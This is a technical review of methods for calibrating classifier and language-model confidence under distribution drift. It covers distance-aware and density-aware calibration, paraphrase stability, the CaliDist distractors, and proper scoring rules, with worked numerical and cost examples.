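Confidence can even rise when it should fall. For image classifiers, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that both random noise and adversarial changes raise confidence in the wrong category. A batch method would treat such a batch as easy. Zou and colleagues say their own method may bring no significant improvement on adversarial inputs.

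Calibration can also worsen less visibly, in one range of confidence. Yu and colleagues looked at the answers to which Qwen3-14B gave a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. Average confidence in this group was about 46 percent on both clean and heavily edited questions, but accuracy fell from 50.9 percent on the clean questions to 33.6 percent on the edited ones. The model's overall ECE barely changed because most answers had higher confidence. An engineer who sends doubtful answers to a person and accepts the rest might set the cut-off in this range.

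The engineer can check part of the assumption before deployment on the corrupted copies already made. If accuracy falls by thirty points from the mildest copy to the strongest but average confidence falls by less than one point, as it might for LLaDA, confidence cannot be used to match a new batch to a copy, and a fixed pooled temperature is the better choice. If confidence falls steadily, the method is usable for drift that acts like the corruption. The check does not cover drift towards obscure subjects or misleading wording, because typos and deleted words do not imitate either.

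## Lowering confidence input by input

A temperature chosen for a whole batch applies equally to every input, even when some are clean and others are full of typos. Adjusting confidence for each input separately requires a sign, available without the correct answer, of which answers deserve less trust. Researchers have tried two: the input's distance from the model's training texts, and whether the answer stays the same when the input is perturbed. Using either sign can also change how answers rank by confidence. A single temperature never changes this ranking when there are two options, and does so only as a side effect when there are more.

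### Mixing the prediction with a uniform guess

In *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, Gasparin and Detommaso (2024) derive a map from distance, called Distance-Aware Calibration, for text classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa.

1. Run the text through the classifier, take the vector that summarises the whole text, and measure its distance $d$ from the nearest vectors of the training texts.
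2. Call the text out-of-domain if $d$ exceeds some threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, so treat it as a random number.
3. Give the threshold an exponential distribution with rate $\varphi$. The chance that it lies below $d$, which would make the text out-of-domain, is then $1 - e^{-\varphi d}$.
4. If the text is in-domain, keep the model's probability $p$. If it is out-of-domain, assume the model knows nothing and give each of the $K$ options the probability $1/K$.
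5. Average the two cases, weighted by their chances:

$$p_{\text{new}} = e^{-\varphi d}\,p + \left(1 - e^{-\varphi d}\right)\frac{1}{K}.$$

Take two classes and a raw confidence of 0.99.

- $\varphi d$ = 0.05 (close to the training texts): 0.951 × 0.99 + 0.049 × 0.5 = 0.97
- $\varphi d$ = 0.5: 0.607 × 0.99 + 0.393 × 0.5 = 0.80
- $\varphi d$ = 2 (far away): 0.135 × 0.99 + 0.865 × 0.5 = 0.57

Gasparin and Detommaso choose the exponential distribution in step 3 for convenience. It suits distances because they are positive, but many other distributions also take only positive values.

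Mixing differs from dividing the scores by a temperature when the model is extremely sure. With $\varphi d$ = 0.5, the mixture turns both 0.99 and 0.9999 into 0.80, because no answer at that distance can get more than 0.803. A temperature of 3.36 also turns 0.99 into 0.80, but it turns 0.9999 into 0.94. The mixture therefore suits a model that is almost certain about garbled text. In an example from the paper, a classifier rates the film-review phrase "simple in form but rich with human events" as positive with a probability of about 1, and after heavy character noise it rates the phrase as negative, again with a probability of about 1. The map leaves the first confidence at 0.99 and lowers the second to 0.58.

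The formula never changes the top answer or raises confidence, so it can only make an underconfident classifier more underconfident.

### How to set the rate

The rate $\varphi$ controls how quickly confidence falls with distance. Gasparin and Detommaso set it using two collections of about a thousand texts each, one of labelled texts from the classifier's own domain and one of texts from an unrelated dataset, which need no task labels. For a film-review classifier, for example, the unrelated texts were requests that people had typed to a dialogue system.

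For each candidate value of $\varphi$, they compute the ECE on the in-domain texts and the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well confidence separates in-domain from foreign texts and equals 1 if every in-domain text gets higher confidence than every foreign one. As $\varphi$ grows, confidence depends more on distance, which tends to help separation but eventually makes the in-domain answers underconfident. The Kneedle algorithm finds the bend in the curve of one measure against the other, beyond which improving one worsens the other too much.

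This procedure doesn't measure how often the classifier is right at a given distance. Foreign texts have no correct answer among the classifier's options, so they can show only that confidence should be lower on distant texts, not how much lower. Gasparin and Detommaso say they avoided fitting on out-of-domain calibration error because it requires labelled data from a new domain with the same task. Perturbed validation texts would supply such labels, so an engineer could fit $\varphi$ on them by log loss.

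The choice of foreign texts matters somewhat. Results were worst and most variable with film reviews as the foreign set, and the drop was larger when the classifier also sorted film reviews. Gasparin and Detommaso suspect the two collections were too alike. The bend can also end up where it doesn't help. In one of four tests of detecting foreign text, RoBERTa's scores with the map match its uncorrected scores to the last digit, which suggests the search settled on a $\varphi$ of about zero.

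### Noisy text and new domains

Gasparin and Detommaso added keyboard typos or random character edits to film reviews and newsgroup posts, at three to five strengths. The distance map had lower ECE than a temperature fitted on clean data, with both kinds of noise and both language models, and the gains were larger beyond the mildest strength. The strongest random setting edits 40 percent of the characters in 60 percent of the words, which leaves strings such as "nivovled in Rneatinq". A classifier can do little better than guess on such text, so a map that pulls confidence towards a uniform guess can easily improve calibration there.

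Changes of domain were harder to handle. The next table gives ECE in percent for classifiers trained on paraphrases of Quora questions and tested on paraphrases from Twitter, and for classifiers trained on one collection of inference problems (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and tested on a more varied collection.

| Task and model | Old domain: temperature | Old domain: distance map | New domain: raw | New domain: temperature | New domain: distance map |
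|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, BERT | 0.8 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| Inference, BERT | 1.5 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 1.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The distance map had roughly half the error of the plain temperature in three of the four new-domain tests and a higher error in the fourth. In the old domain, the plain temperature had the lower error in three of four tests. These comparisons all use expected calibration error (ECE), since Gasparin and Detommaso report no Brier scores or log loss.

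The method is hard to apply to a large language model because it needs the training texts and a vector for each one, and few people outside the developer have either. One could instead measure distance from a few thousand typical user questions, but that is a different quantity, so $\varphi$ would have to be refitted from scratch.

### The image method with the same initials

Tomani and colleagues had published density-aware calibration, also abbreviated DAC, a year earlier. It too trusts an image less the further it lies from the training images, but the confidence changes through the scores. Each image gets its own divisor,

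$$S(x) = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_L s_L,$$

where $s_l$ is the distance from the image to its $k$-th nearest training image (between the 10th and the 200th, depending on the dataset), measured inside layer $l$ of the network. Dividing the scores by $S(x)$ works like a temperature. The fitting procedure picks the weights with the lowest squared error on ordinary validation images, and it forbids negative values for $w_1$ to $w_L$ because those would make outliers more confident. An ordinary map, such as a single temperature, then corrects the result.

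The image method needs no data from other domains because it fits its weights to the differences in distance among ordinary validation images. But it has to extrapolate from these small distances to the large ones that drift produces. It can also raise confidence where the divisor is below 1. Its largest weights fell on layers before the last, never on the final scores, the only input that most calibration maps use.

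On corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images, adding the density step lowered average ECE in 59 of 60 combinations of network and map. In the exception, ECE rose from 11.0 to 15.0 percent. With a plain temperature, the reduction ranged from almost nothing on one ImageNet network (8.81 to 8.79 percent) to 5 percentage points on a CIFAR-100 network (11.5 to 6.5 percent). Brier scores changed much less, for example from 0.636 to 0.633 on an ImageNet ResNet-152 and from 0.678 to 0.655 on that CIFAR-100 network. On a vision transformer, the network type closest to a language model, raw confidence was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 3.78 percent. Adding the density step gave about the same ECE with a plain temperature (3.80 percent) and a lower one with ensemble temperature scaling (3.34 percent).

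### Asking the question again in other words

Measuring distance requires access to the model's internals. People who use a language model through a paid service usually lack that access, but they can send an altered version of the question and check whether the answer changes.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures stability, $s$, as the share of answer pairs that agree across rewordings of one problem. If five wordings produce the answers C, C, C, C and A, six of the ten pairs agree, and $s$ is 0.6. If they produce C, C, A, A and B, only two pairs agree, and $s$ is 0.2.

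One way to use $s$ is to give Platt scaling a second input. If $p$ is raw confidence and $q$ the corrected one, the map is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\,s + c,$$

and the engineer fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ by log loss on validation questions. With $a$ = 0.4, $b$ = 2 and $c$ = −1, an answer with a raw confidence of 0.95 gets 0.90 if every wording agrees, 0.80 if $s$ is 0.6 and 0.64 if $s$ is 0.2. A temperature would give all three the same number.

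The rewordings at deployment have to come from the same procedure as those in the validation set. According to *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), a change of wording can invalidate a calibration fitted under another wording, even when the evidence in the question stays the same. The paper also argues against measuring a rewording by the number of edited words, because a long paraphrase can keep the meaning while one negation reverses it. The better measure is how far the model's output probabilities move.

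### Stability that sets one temperature for everyone

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, perturb images inside the network. At an early layer, they split an image's features into *style* (the mean and spread of each channel) and *content* (what remains after removing the style). They can then give one image the style of another.

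A test on pictures from an unfamiliar domain motivated them. They ran the model on each picture in four styles and measured how much its scores varied. Calibration error was highest for the pictures whose scores varied most, and the model was overconfident on the top 5 percent. The same held when they added noise to the content.

The map is an ordinary temperature, T, fitted by a different rule. Choi and colleagues add two penalties to the log loss, each with its own weight. The first measures the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the softened prediction for an image and the raw prediction for the same content in another image's style. The second makes the same comparison, but with the image's content replaced by that of another image in the same category. If the model gives an image 0.95 for one of two categories, but only 0.60 after a change of style, the first penalty is 0.33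 at T = 1 and 0.09 at T = 2.1, which softens 0.95 to 0.80. Predictions that change under these swaps therefore push T up.

The method applies the same T to every new image, so stability determines how much to soften answers overall, not which ones to soften. The pooled fit has the same limitation and the same weakness on easy inputs. Choi and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on three domains and tested it on the fourth. The table gives average ECE in percent.

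| Test data | Raw | Clean temperature | Pooled fit on noise | Consistency-guided | Temperature fitted on test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 9.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| PACS, photos only | 1.3 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Office-Home | 10.5 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Digits from four sources | 12.6 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 16.9 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.7 |

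The method had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets among those that did not use test labels, and on PACS it came close to the temperature that labels would have given. But it raised the ECE on photos more than sixfold, because the network had started from ImageNet photographs and its confidence there did not need lowering. The method also depends on having several labelled domains. When Choi and colleagues trained on one domain and calibrated on two, accuracy fell from 78 to 50 percent and the method's ECE rose to 12.1 percent, only about a point better than the other methods. They measured calibration only with ECE and did not report Brier scores.

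The network runs only once on each new image, because the extra passes happen during fitting. Each extra pass starts from the early layer where the style swap takes place. Style and content are harder to separate in text than in images, but an engineer could replace the style swap with a paraphrase and keep the rest of the rule.

### Distractors in the prompt

*CaliDist*, by Mohammad Anas Jawad and Cornelia Caragea, does adjust each answer separately, and it is the only one of these methods with results on generative language models. The distractors point to a wrong answer, unlike the neutral sentences that Delaunay added. For each label the model did not choose, the method adds one or two of them to the prompt, in one of three styles:

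- an assertion, such as a claim that an expert or Wikipedia gives the other label as the answer
- a question, such as "Do you think the answer could be ...?"
- a corruption of the input itself, such as an extra sentence in a passage announcing that it contradicts the other passage.

The model answers each distracted prompt, and the method turns the answers into a multiplier in four steps.

1. *Prediction instability* $\mu$ is the average, over the distracted prompts, of the confidence in the new answer if the answer changed and zero if it did not.
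2. *Confidence instability* $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the original confidence $p$ and the average confidence under distraction.
3. The reliability score is $\lambda = (1-\mu)/\delta$, with a tiny constant added to $\delta$ to avoid division by zero. The method then rescales $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10 across the validation set.
4. The final confidence is $p$ times $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)})$.

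The engineer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on 200 labelled questions for each dataset and model, by trying 10,000 pairs of values and keeping the pair with the lowest Brier score. Jawad and Caragea give three examples with $p$ = 0.9, $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 1, leaving out the rescaling.

- The answer flips every time, and the model is 0.95 confident in its new answers: $\mu$ = 0.95, $\delta$ = 0.05, $\lambda$ = 1, and the final confidence is 0.24.
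- The answer mostly holds but average confidence drops to 0.4: $\mu$ = 0.1, $\delta$ = 0.5, $\lambda$ = 1.8, and the final confidence is 0.41.
- Neither the answer nor the confidence moves much: $\mu$ = 0.05, $\delta$ = 0, $\lambda$ is enormous, and the confidence stays at 0.90.

The rescaling is a weak point because a single very small $\delta$ can distort it. A validation question with $\delta$ = 0.0001 has a $\lambda$ near 10,000 and sets the top of the scale. Questions with $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.5 are then rescaled to 0.02 and 0.002, so their multipliers are practically equal even though one answer was ten times as unstable as the other. Very confident models are the most likely to produce such a small $\delta$, because their probabilities stay close to 1 with or without distraction. Capping $\lambda$ before rescaling would avoid this.

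The table shows ECE and Brier score for assertion distractors, averaged over seven classification and multiple-choice datasets for the four open models and over three datasets for the two commercial ones.

| Model | Raw ECE / Brier | Temperature ECE / Brier | CaliDist ECE / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 / 0.209 | 0.074 / 0.182 | 0.044 / 0.180 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 / 0.211 | 0.081 / 0.188 | 0.043 / 0.181 |
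| Qwen3 8B | 0.263 / 0.265 | 0.241 / 0.250 | 0.038 / 0.176 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.351 / 0.351 | 0.324 / 0.333 | 0.046 / 0.210 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 / 0.208 | | 0.036 / 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 / 0.177 | | 0.043 / 0.133 |

CaliDist's gains over raw confidence are large everywhere. Its gains over temperature scaling are less convincing for Qwen3 and Gemma, because the temperatures there seem badly fitted. On a two-option paraphrase task, temperature scaling lowered Qwen3's ECE only from 0.395 to 0.388. The model was right about 60 percent of the time, and a large enough T can lower two-option confidence to any value above 0.5, so a good T should have removed most of that error. On Llama and Phi, where temperature scaling clearly worked, CaliDist lowered the Brier score by only about a further 0.001 and 0.006, before accounting for rounding in the table.

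Jawad and Caragea also report that, for Qwen3, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one rose on all four datasets they checked. For example, it rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on commonsense questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on paraphrases. This is the strongest evidence that the distractors add information about individual answers.

The method did almost nothing for the two commercial models when they stated their confidence in words. With assertions, ECE went from 0.119 to 0.122 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.127 to 0.130 for Gemini. One reason may be underconfidence, which a multiplier below 1 cannot correct. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, Gemini's ECE was 0.226 both without correction and with each style of distractor. Judging by its token probabilities, Gemini gets about 90 percent of these questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.10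 of that ECE and the rest must be underconfidence.

Results on free-form arithmetic problems were mixed. CaliDist had the lowest ECE for Llama (0.055), but agreement among 15 sampled answers was close (0.061) and had a much better Brier score, 0.078 against 0.141.

Nearly all these tests draw the 200 fitting questions and the test questions from the same dataset, so they measure ordinary calibration, not calibration under drift. The one exception fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on easier datasets and applied them to harder ones, where the recalibrated confidence still beat raw confidence. Jawad and Caragea leave open whether models much larger than 10 billion parameters would ignore the distractors. If they did, stability would be the same for every question and carry no information.

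### What each method costs to run

With $c$ labels and $m$ distractors for each label not chosen, CaliDist makes $1 + m(c-1)$ calls to the model.

| Method | Model calls for one new question |
|---|---|
| Distance-aware and density-aware calibration | 1, plus a search for the nearest training examples |
| Consistency-guided temperature scaling | 1 |
| Agreement over five wordings | 5, plus the calls that write the rewordings |
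| CaliDist, $m$ = 1, with 2, 4 or 10 labels | 2, 4 or 10 |
| CaliDist, $m$ = 2, with 2, 4 or 10 labels | 3, 7 or 19 |
| Agreement among 15 samples | 15 |

Jawad and Caragea list three calls for a four-label task, which appears to leave out the call that produced the original answer. Distracted prompts are also longer, about 1,400 tokens against 1,060 in their example, so one distractor per label uses about five times as many input tokens as a single call. They present the method as more efficient than sampling 15 answers. That holds for few labels but not for ten labels with two distractors each, and their main results for assertions use two per label. On the four-label task, using one assertion per label instead of two raised Llama's ECE from 0.058 to 0.080. The distracted prompts depend on the first answer, so they can run in parallel only after it arrives.

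### Answers that are stable and wrong

Perturbing the input exposes answers the model partly guessed, but it cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time, such as a false belief about a minor historical figure.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that models give the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70 to 85 percent of questions, and that some of the most consistent models have low accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed the share of wrong answers by at most 2.3 percentage points in eight of nine model set-ups. GPT-4.1, for example, was wrong on 14.1 percent of the original questions and 14.9 percent of the paraphrased ones. These are totals, so some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but they are consistent with many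 errors surviving rewording.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 validation questions, each with a raw confidence of 0.95. On 800 of them the answer is stable, and 680 of those are right. On the other 200 it is unstable, and 80 are right.

- One temperature gives every answer 0.76, the overall accuracy. The Brier score (counting only the chosen answer) is 0.182.
- A map that also uses stability gives the stable answers 0.85 and the unstable ones 0.40. The Brier score falls to 0.150.
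- Of the 240 wrong answers, 120 are stable and now have a confidence of 0.85, the same as the 680 stable answers that are right.

So a fitted map can learn how often stable answers are wrong and lower the confidence in all of them by the right amount, but it cannot identify which ones are wrong. A cut-off at 0.8 would accept all 120 stable mistakes and reject the other 120 mistakes.

The map also has to be able to lower the confidence of stable answers. In the illustrations above, CaliDist's multiplier approaches 1 for the most stable answers, but the fitted values can keep it lower. At one extreme of the search range ($\alpha$ = 5, $\beta$ = 0.1), even an answer with the top reliability score keeps only 62 percent of its raw confidence. The least stable answers keep 38 percent, so the map separates the two groups less sharply. Platt scaling with stability as a second input has no such limit,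 because its constant $c$ can lower the confidence of every answer. Distance-Aware Calibration has no equivalent adjustment, so a question close to the training texts keeps its raw confidence however often the model gets such questions wrong.

Drift makes the problem worse if it lowers the accuracy of stable answers without changing how many there are. If that accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.60, the map still assigns them a confidence of 0.85, and the perturbations don't reveal the drop. Fitting the map on perturbed validation questions would help only if those questions also produced stable mistakes, as the misspelled mathematics problems that Yadav and colleagues gave LLaDA probably did. Otherwise, labels are needed, but a small number is enough to detect a large change. If a person checks 100 stable answers from recent traffic, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 points,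 so a fall of 25 points would be obvious.

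## What the softer confidence costs on ordinary inputs

A pooled map guards against drift by lowering confidence on every input, including those that have not changed. Both Tomani and colleagues and *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* found that a pooled temperature calibrates clean or mildly damaged images worse than a temperature fitted on clean images does. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how much drift occurs and on how the gains and losses are added up, which ECE does not specify.

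### Sharpness and proper scores

A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts lack *sharpness*. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery define sharpness as the concentration of the forecast probabilities, which depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration, so a sharper forecast is better only if it is still calibrated.

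They wrote about continuous quantities such as wind speed, and one of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew a centre at random and then an outcome near it. One forecaster saw the centre, while another ignored it and issued the same wide forecast every time. Both passed the standard calibration check, and their 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90.0 and 90.7 percent of the time. But the first forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the second's.

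A classifier's sharpness is how far its confidences are from an uninformative guess, which is 0.5 with two options. A larger temperature T makes the classifier less sharp.

A *proper score* is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Log loss and the Brier score are proper, but some natural-looking scores are not. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability 0.7, and its reward is the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be correct. Stating a confidence $q$ then earns $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$ on average, which is highest at $q = 1$. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models trained by rewarding correct answers. Log loss and the Brier score are instead lowest on average at $q = 0.7$.

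Proper scores take account of calibration and sharpness together. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits into three parts. For log loss on the question "is the chosen answer right?", the split is

$$\text{average log loss} = H(\bar a) \;-\; \text{avg}\,D(a_c \,\|\, \bar a) \;+\; \text{avg}\,D(a_c \,\|\, c).$$

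Here $c$ is the stated confidence, $a_c$ the accuracy among answers with that confidence, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. The two functions are

$$H(a) = -a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a), \qquad D(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, and $D$ is zero when $a = b$ and positive otherwise. The first term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how often the model is right. The second, *resolution*, is large when accuracy varies a lot with confidence, and it lowers the loss. The third is the calibration error, which raises the loss.

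The Brier score has the same structure with simpler terms. It equals $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, minus the average of $(a_c-\bar a)^2$, plus the average of $(a_c-c)^2$. For an event that happens half the time, always announcing 50 percent scores 0.25 − 0 + 0 = 0.25. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) compares a forecast with zero resolution, like this one, to a forecast that announces 80 percent half the time and 20 percent otherwise. If the second forecast is calibrated, it scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

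Some authors, including Bröcker, also call the resolution term "sharpness". Sharpness and resolution differ when a forecast is miscalibrated. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 is very sharp but has no resolution.

Bröcker also shows that, among all forecasts computable from the stated confidences, the one with the lowest expected loss replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. Calibration maps try to do this, but a pooled map uses the accuracy on a stream that an engineer constructed.

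### One classifier on two kinds of input

Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into complaints and other messages, and is right on 90 percent of ordinary messages and 70 percent of drifted ones. For simplicity, assume the score of its chosen answer always exceeds the other score by a *margin* $m$ of 3, on both kinds of message. With two options, the confidence after temperature scaling is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, so the raw confidence, at $T=1$, is 0.95. Confidence equals an accuracy $a$ when $T = m/\ln(a/(1-a))$.

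- Clean messages: T = 3 / ln(0.90/0.10) = 1.37
- Drifted messages: T = 3 / ln(0.70/0.30) = 3.54
- An even pool of both, with accuracy 0.80: T = 3 / ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.16

The pooled map gives every message a confidence of 0.80. That is 10 percentage points too low on clean messages and 10 too high on drifted ones. On an even mixture of the two, these errors cancel and ECE is zero.

Log loss on each kind of message separately shows both errors.

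| Messages | Clean map (confidence 0.90) | Pooled map (confidence 0.80) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, accuracy 0.90 | 0.3251 | 0.3618 | 0.0367 worse |
| Drifted, accuracy 0.70 | 0.7645 | 0.6390 | 0.1255 better |

The losses in the first row are 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 for the clean map and 0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 1.609 for the pooled one. The pooled map raises the loss on ordinary messages by about 11 percent and lowers it on drifted ones by about 16 percent. The decrease per drifted message is more than three times the increase per ordinary message because the clean map is 20 points off under drift, while the pooled map is at most 10 points off.

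If a share $d$ of the messages has drifted, the pooled fit does better overall when $d \times 0.1255$ exceeds $(1-d) \times 0.0367$. The two are equal at $d$ = 0.0367 / 0.1622, or about 23 percent. If the drift came as a single episode, such as a new product line that changed every message, it would have to last almost three months of the year to reach that share.

The two maps have equal loss when the classifier's accuracy over all its messages is 85.5 percent, and the pooled map has the lower loss when accuracy is below that. Mild drift may therefore never justify a pooled fit of this strength. If every message changed but accuracy fell only from 90 to 87 percent, the clean map would still have the lower loss.

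The break-even share also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, counting only the chosen answer, the pooled map worsens the score by 0.01 on a clean message and improves it by 0.03 on a drifted one, so it breaks even when 25 percent of messages are drifted.

### The share of perturbed data is a bet

An engineer can pool the two kinds of data unevenly, by choosing how many perturbed copies to include or by giving the clean copies more weight in the log loss. The next table shows how this choice changes the example.

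| Perturbed share of the pool | Fitted T | Confidence | Cost per clean message | Gain per drifted message | Break-even share of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 5% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 12% |
| 50% | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.037 | 0.125 | 23% |
| 90% | 3.18 | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 39% |

Because log loss is proper, the best single confidence for a stream of inputs is the model's overall accuracy on it. Recalibration therefore gives the lowest loss when the perturbed share of the pool matches the share of drifted inputs that later arrive, so choosing that share means guessing how much drift will come. By using a mostly noisy pool, Tomani and colleagues in effect guess that most inputs will be damaged.

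Including a small share of perturbed data in recalibration protects against drift and does little harm on clean inputs. For small reductions in confidence, the harm on clean inputs grows roughly with the square of the reduction, while the gain under drift grows in proportion to it. With 10 percent perturbed data, the gain per drifted message is about twenty times the harm per clean one.

An engineer with no idea how much drift to expect might instead limit the worst case. In this example, a T of 2.10 gives a loss 0.033 above the ideal temperature's on each kind of message, and any other single T does worse on one of them. The even pool comes close, with excess losses of 0.037 on clean messages and 0.028 on drifted ones. This is a fair argument for an even split when the engineer has no other information, but it assumes that drift would lower accuracy to about 70 percent.

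### When one temperature is enough

The two kinds of message conflict because they have the same margin. If the margin shrank to about 1.16 under drift, raw confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. Dividing the margin by the clean map's temperature of 1.37 would then give 0.85, which corresponds to the correct confidence of 0.70. The clean map would be right for both kinds of message, and nobody would need a perturbed validation set.

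Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the margin drops to 2 under drift. The clean map then gives drifted messages a confidence of 0.81, still 11 points too high. Fitting the temperature on an even pool now gives 1.68, which lowers confidence to 0.86 on clean messages and 0.77 on drifted ones. The errors are 4 and 7 points instead of 10 and 10. The more a model's confidence falls on its own under drift, the less a pooled fit harms calibration on clean messages, but the less it improves calibration on drifted ones.

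A more flexible map can do better here. Platt scaling can multiply the margin by 1.35 and subtract 1.85, which turns a margin of 3 into a confidence of 0.90 and a margin of 2 into 0.70. Isotonic regression or histogram binning could learn the same two values, which fits the in-domain results that Tomani and colleagues reported for pooled isotonic regression. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) instead uses a neural network to compute a separate temperature for each prediction, which leaves the chosen answers unchanged.

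No map of this kind helps when the scores are identical on clean and drifted inputs, as in the original example. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that a forecast's expected loss splits into three parts: the loss from using the available information badly, the loss from lacking some further piece of information, and the loss that would remain even with that information. On an even mixture of clean and drifted messages, the three maps below differ only in the first two parts.

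| Map | Information used badly | Information missing | Remainder | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean temperature | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.468 | 0.545 |
| Pooled temperature | 0 | 0.032 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| Separate temperature for each kind of message | 0 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The pooled fit removes the first part entirely. The remaining 0.032 is the gain that would come from distinguishing drifted messages from clean ones, and it is the most that the batch and per-input methods could add in this example.

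More flexible recalibration methods overfit more on a small validation set. In a standard large-sample approximation, the extra log loss from fitting $k$ free parameters on $n$ independent answers is about $k/(2n)$. With 100 answers, that is 0.005 for a temperature and 0.05 for a histogram with ten bins, which is more than the pooled temperature adds on clean inputs. With 1,000 answers, the histogram's figure drops to 0.005.

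The approximation leaves out the worst case, in which a bin contains no mistakes. This happens 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰) for a bin of ten answers with a true accuracy of 0.90. Histogram binning then assigns that bin a confidence of exactly 1, and the first mistake there after deployment has an infinite log loss. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every bin prevents this, because the confidence for ten right answers out of ten becomes 11/12, or about 0.92.

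### A cut-off at 0.85

Many users of a classifier need a decision about whether to accept each answer more than they need a probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the usual rule, in which the system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the question to a person.

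Suppose a wrong automatic reply to a customer costs a company $20, and having an employee read the message costs $3. Replying automatically is cheaper when the chance of a mistake is below 3/20, so the company sets its confidence threshold at 0.85. Every message in the example has a confidence of 0.90 with the clean map and gets an automatic reply, but with the pooled map the confidence drops to 0.80 and every message goes to an employee.

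- 1,000 clean messages: 100 mistakes at $20 come to $2,000 with the clean map. The pooled map costs $3,000 in reading time.
- 1,000 drifted messages: 300 mistakes come to $6,000 with the clean map. The pooled map again costs $3,000.
- The pooled map is cheaper if more than 25 percent of messages have drifted.
- Separate temperatures would give clean messages 0.90 and drifted ones 0.70, at a cost of $2,000 and $3,000.

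The all-or-nothing result comes from giving every message the same margin. If the clean messages were instead split evenly among margins of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the clean temperature were right for all of them, the clean map would accept 75 percent of them with 94 percent accuracy. The pooled temperature of 2.16 would accept 50 percent with 96 percent accuracy. Employees would read twice as many ordinary messages as with the clean map, and the accuracy of the accepted answers would exceed their average confidence of 0.89.

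Softening matters here because the company derived its threshold from costs and applies it to the corrected confidence. A threshold of 0.75 on the pooled confidence accepts the same answers as 0.85 on the clean one, since both require a margin of at least 2.37. If the company had instead chosen its threshold by searching for acceptable accuracy on labelled messages, repeating the search with the pooled map would have accepted the same answers. The problem arises when a team replaces the map but keeps the old threshold.

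### When softening reorders the answers

Those two thresholds are equivalent because, with two options, confidence depends only on the margin, and any positive temperature preserves the order of the margins.

With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. This can happen, for example, between two four-option questions when T goes from 1 to 2.

| Question | Scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
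|---|---|---|---|
| One strong rival | 6, 5, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Three weak rivals | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Softening raises the probability of weak rivals proportionally more than that of a strong one, and the second question has three weak rivals. There is no reason to expect the new order to be better or worse than the old one. Rabanser and Papernot note that earlier researchers disagreed, with one group arguing that calibration can harm abstention and another finding that temperature scaling can help it. In their own analysis, maps that only stretch or compress confidence rarely change the ranking much, so these maps do little to bring a system closer to one that accepts its right answers first.

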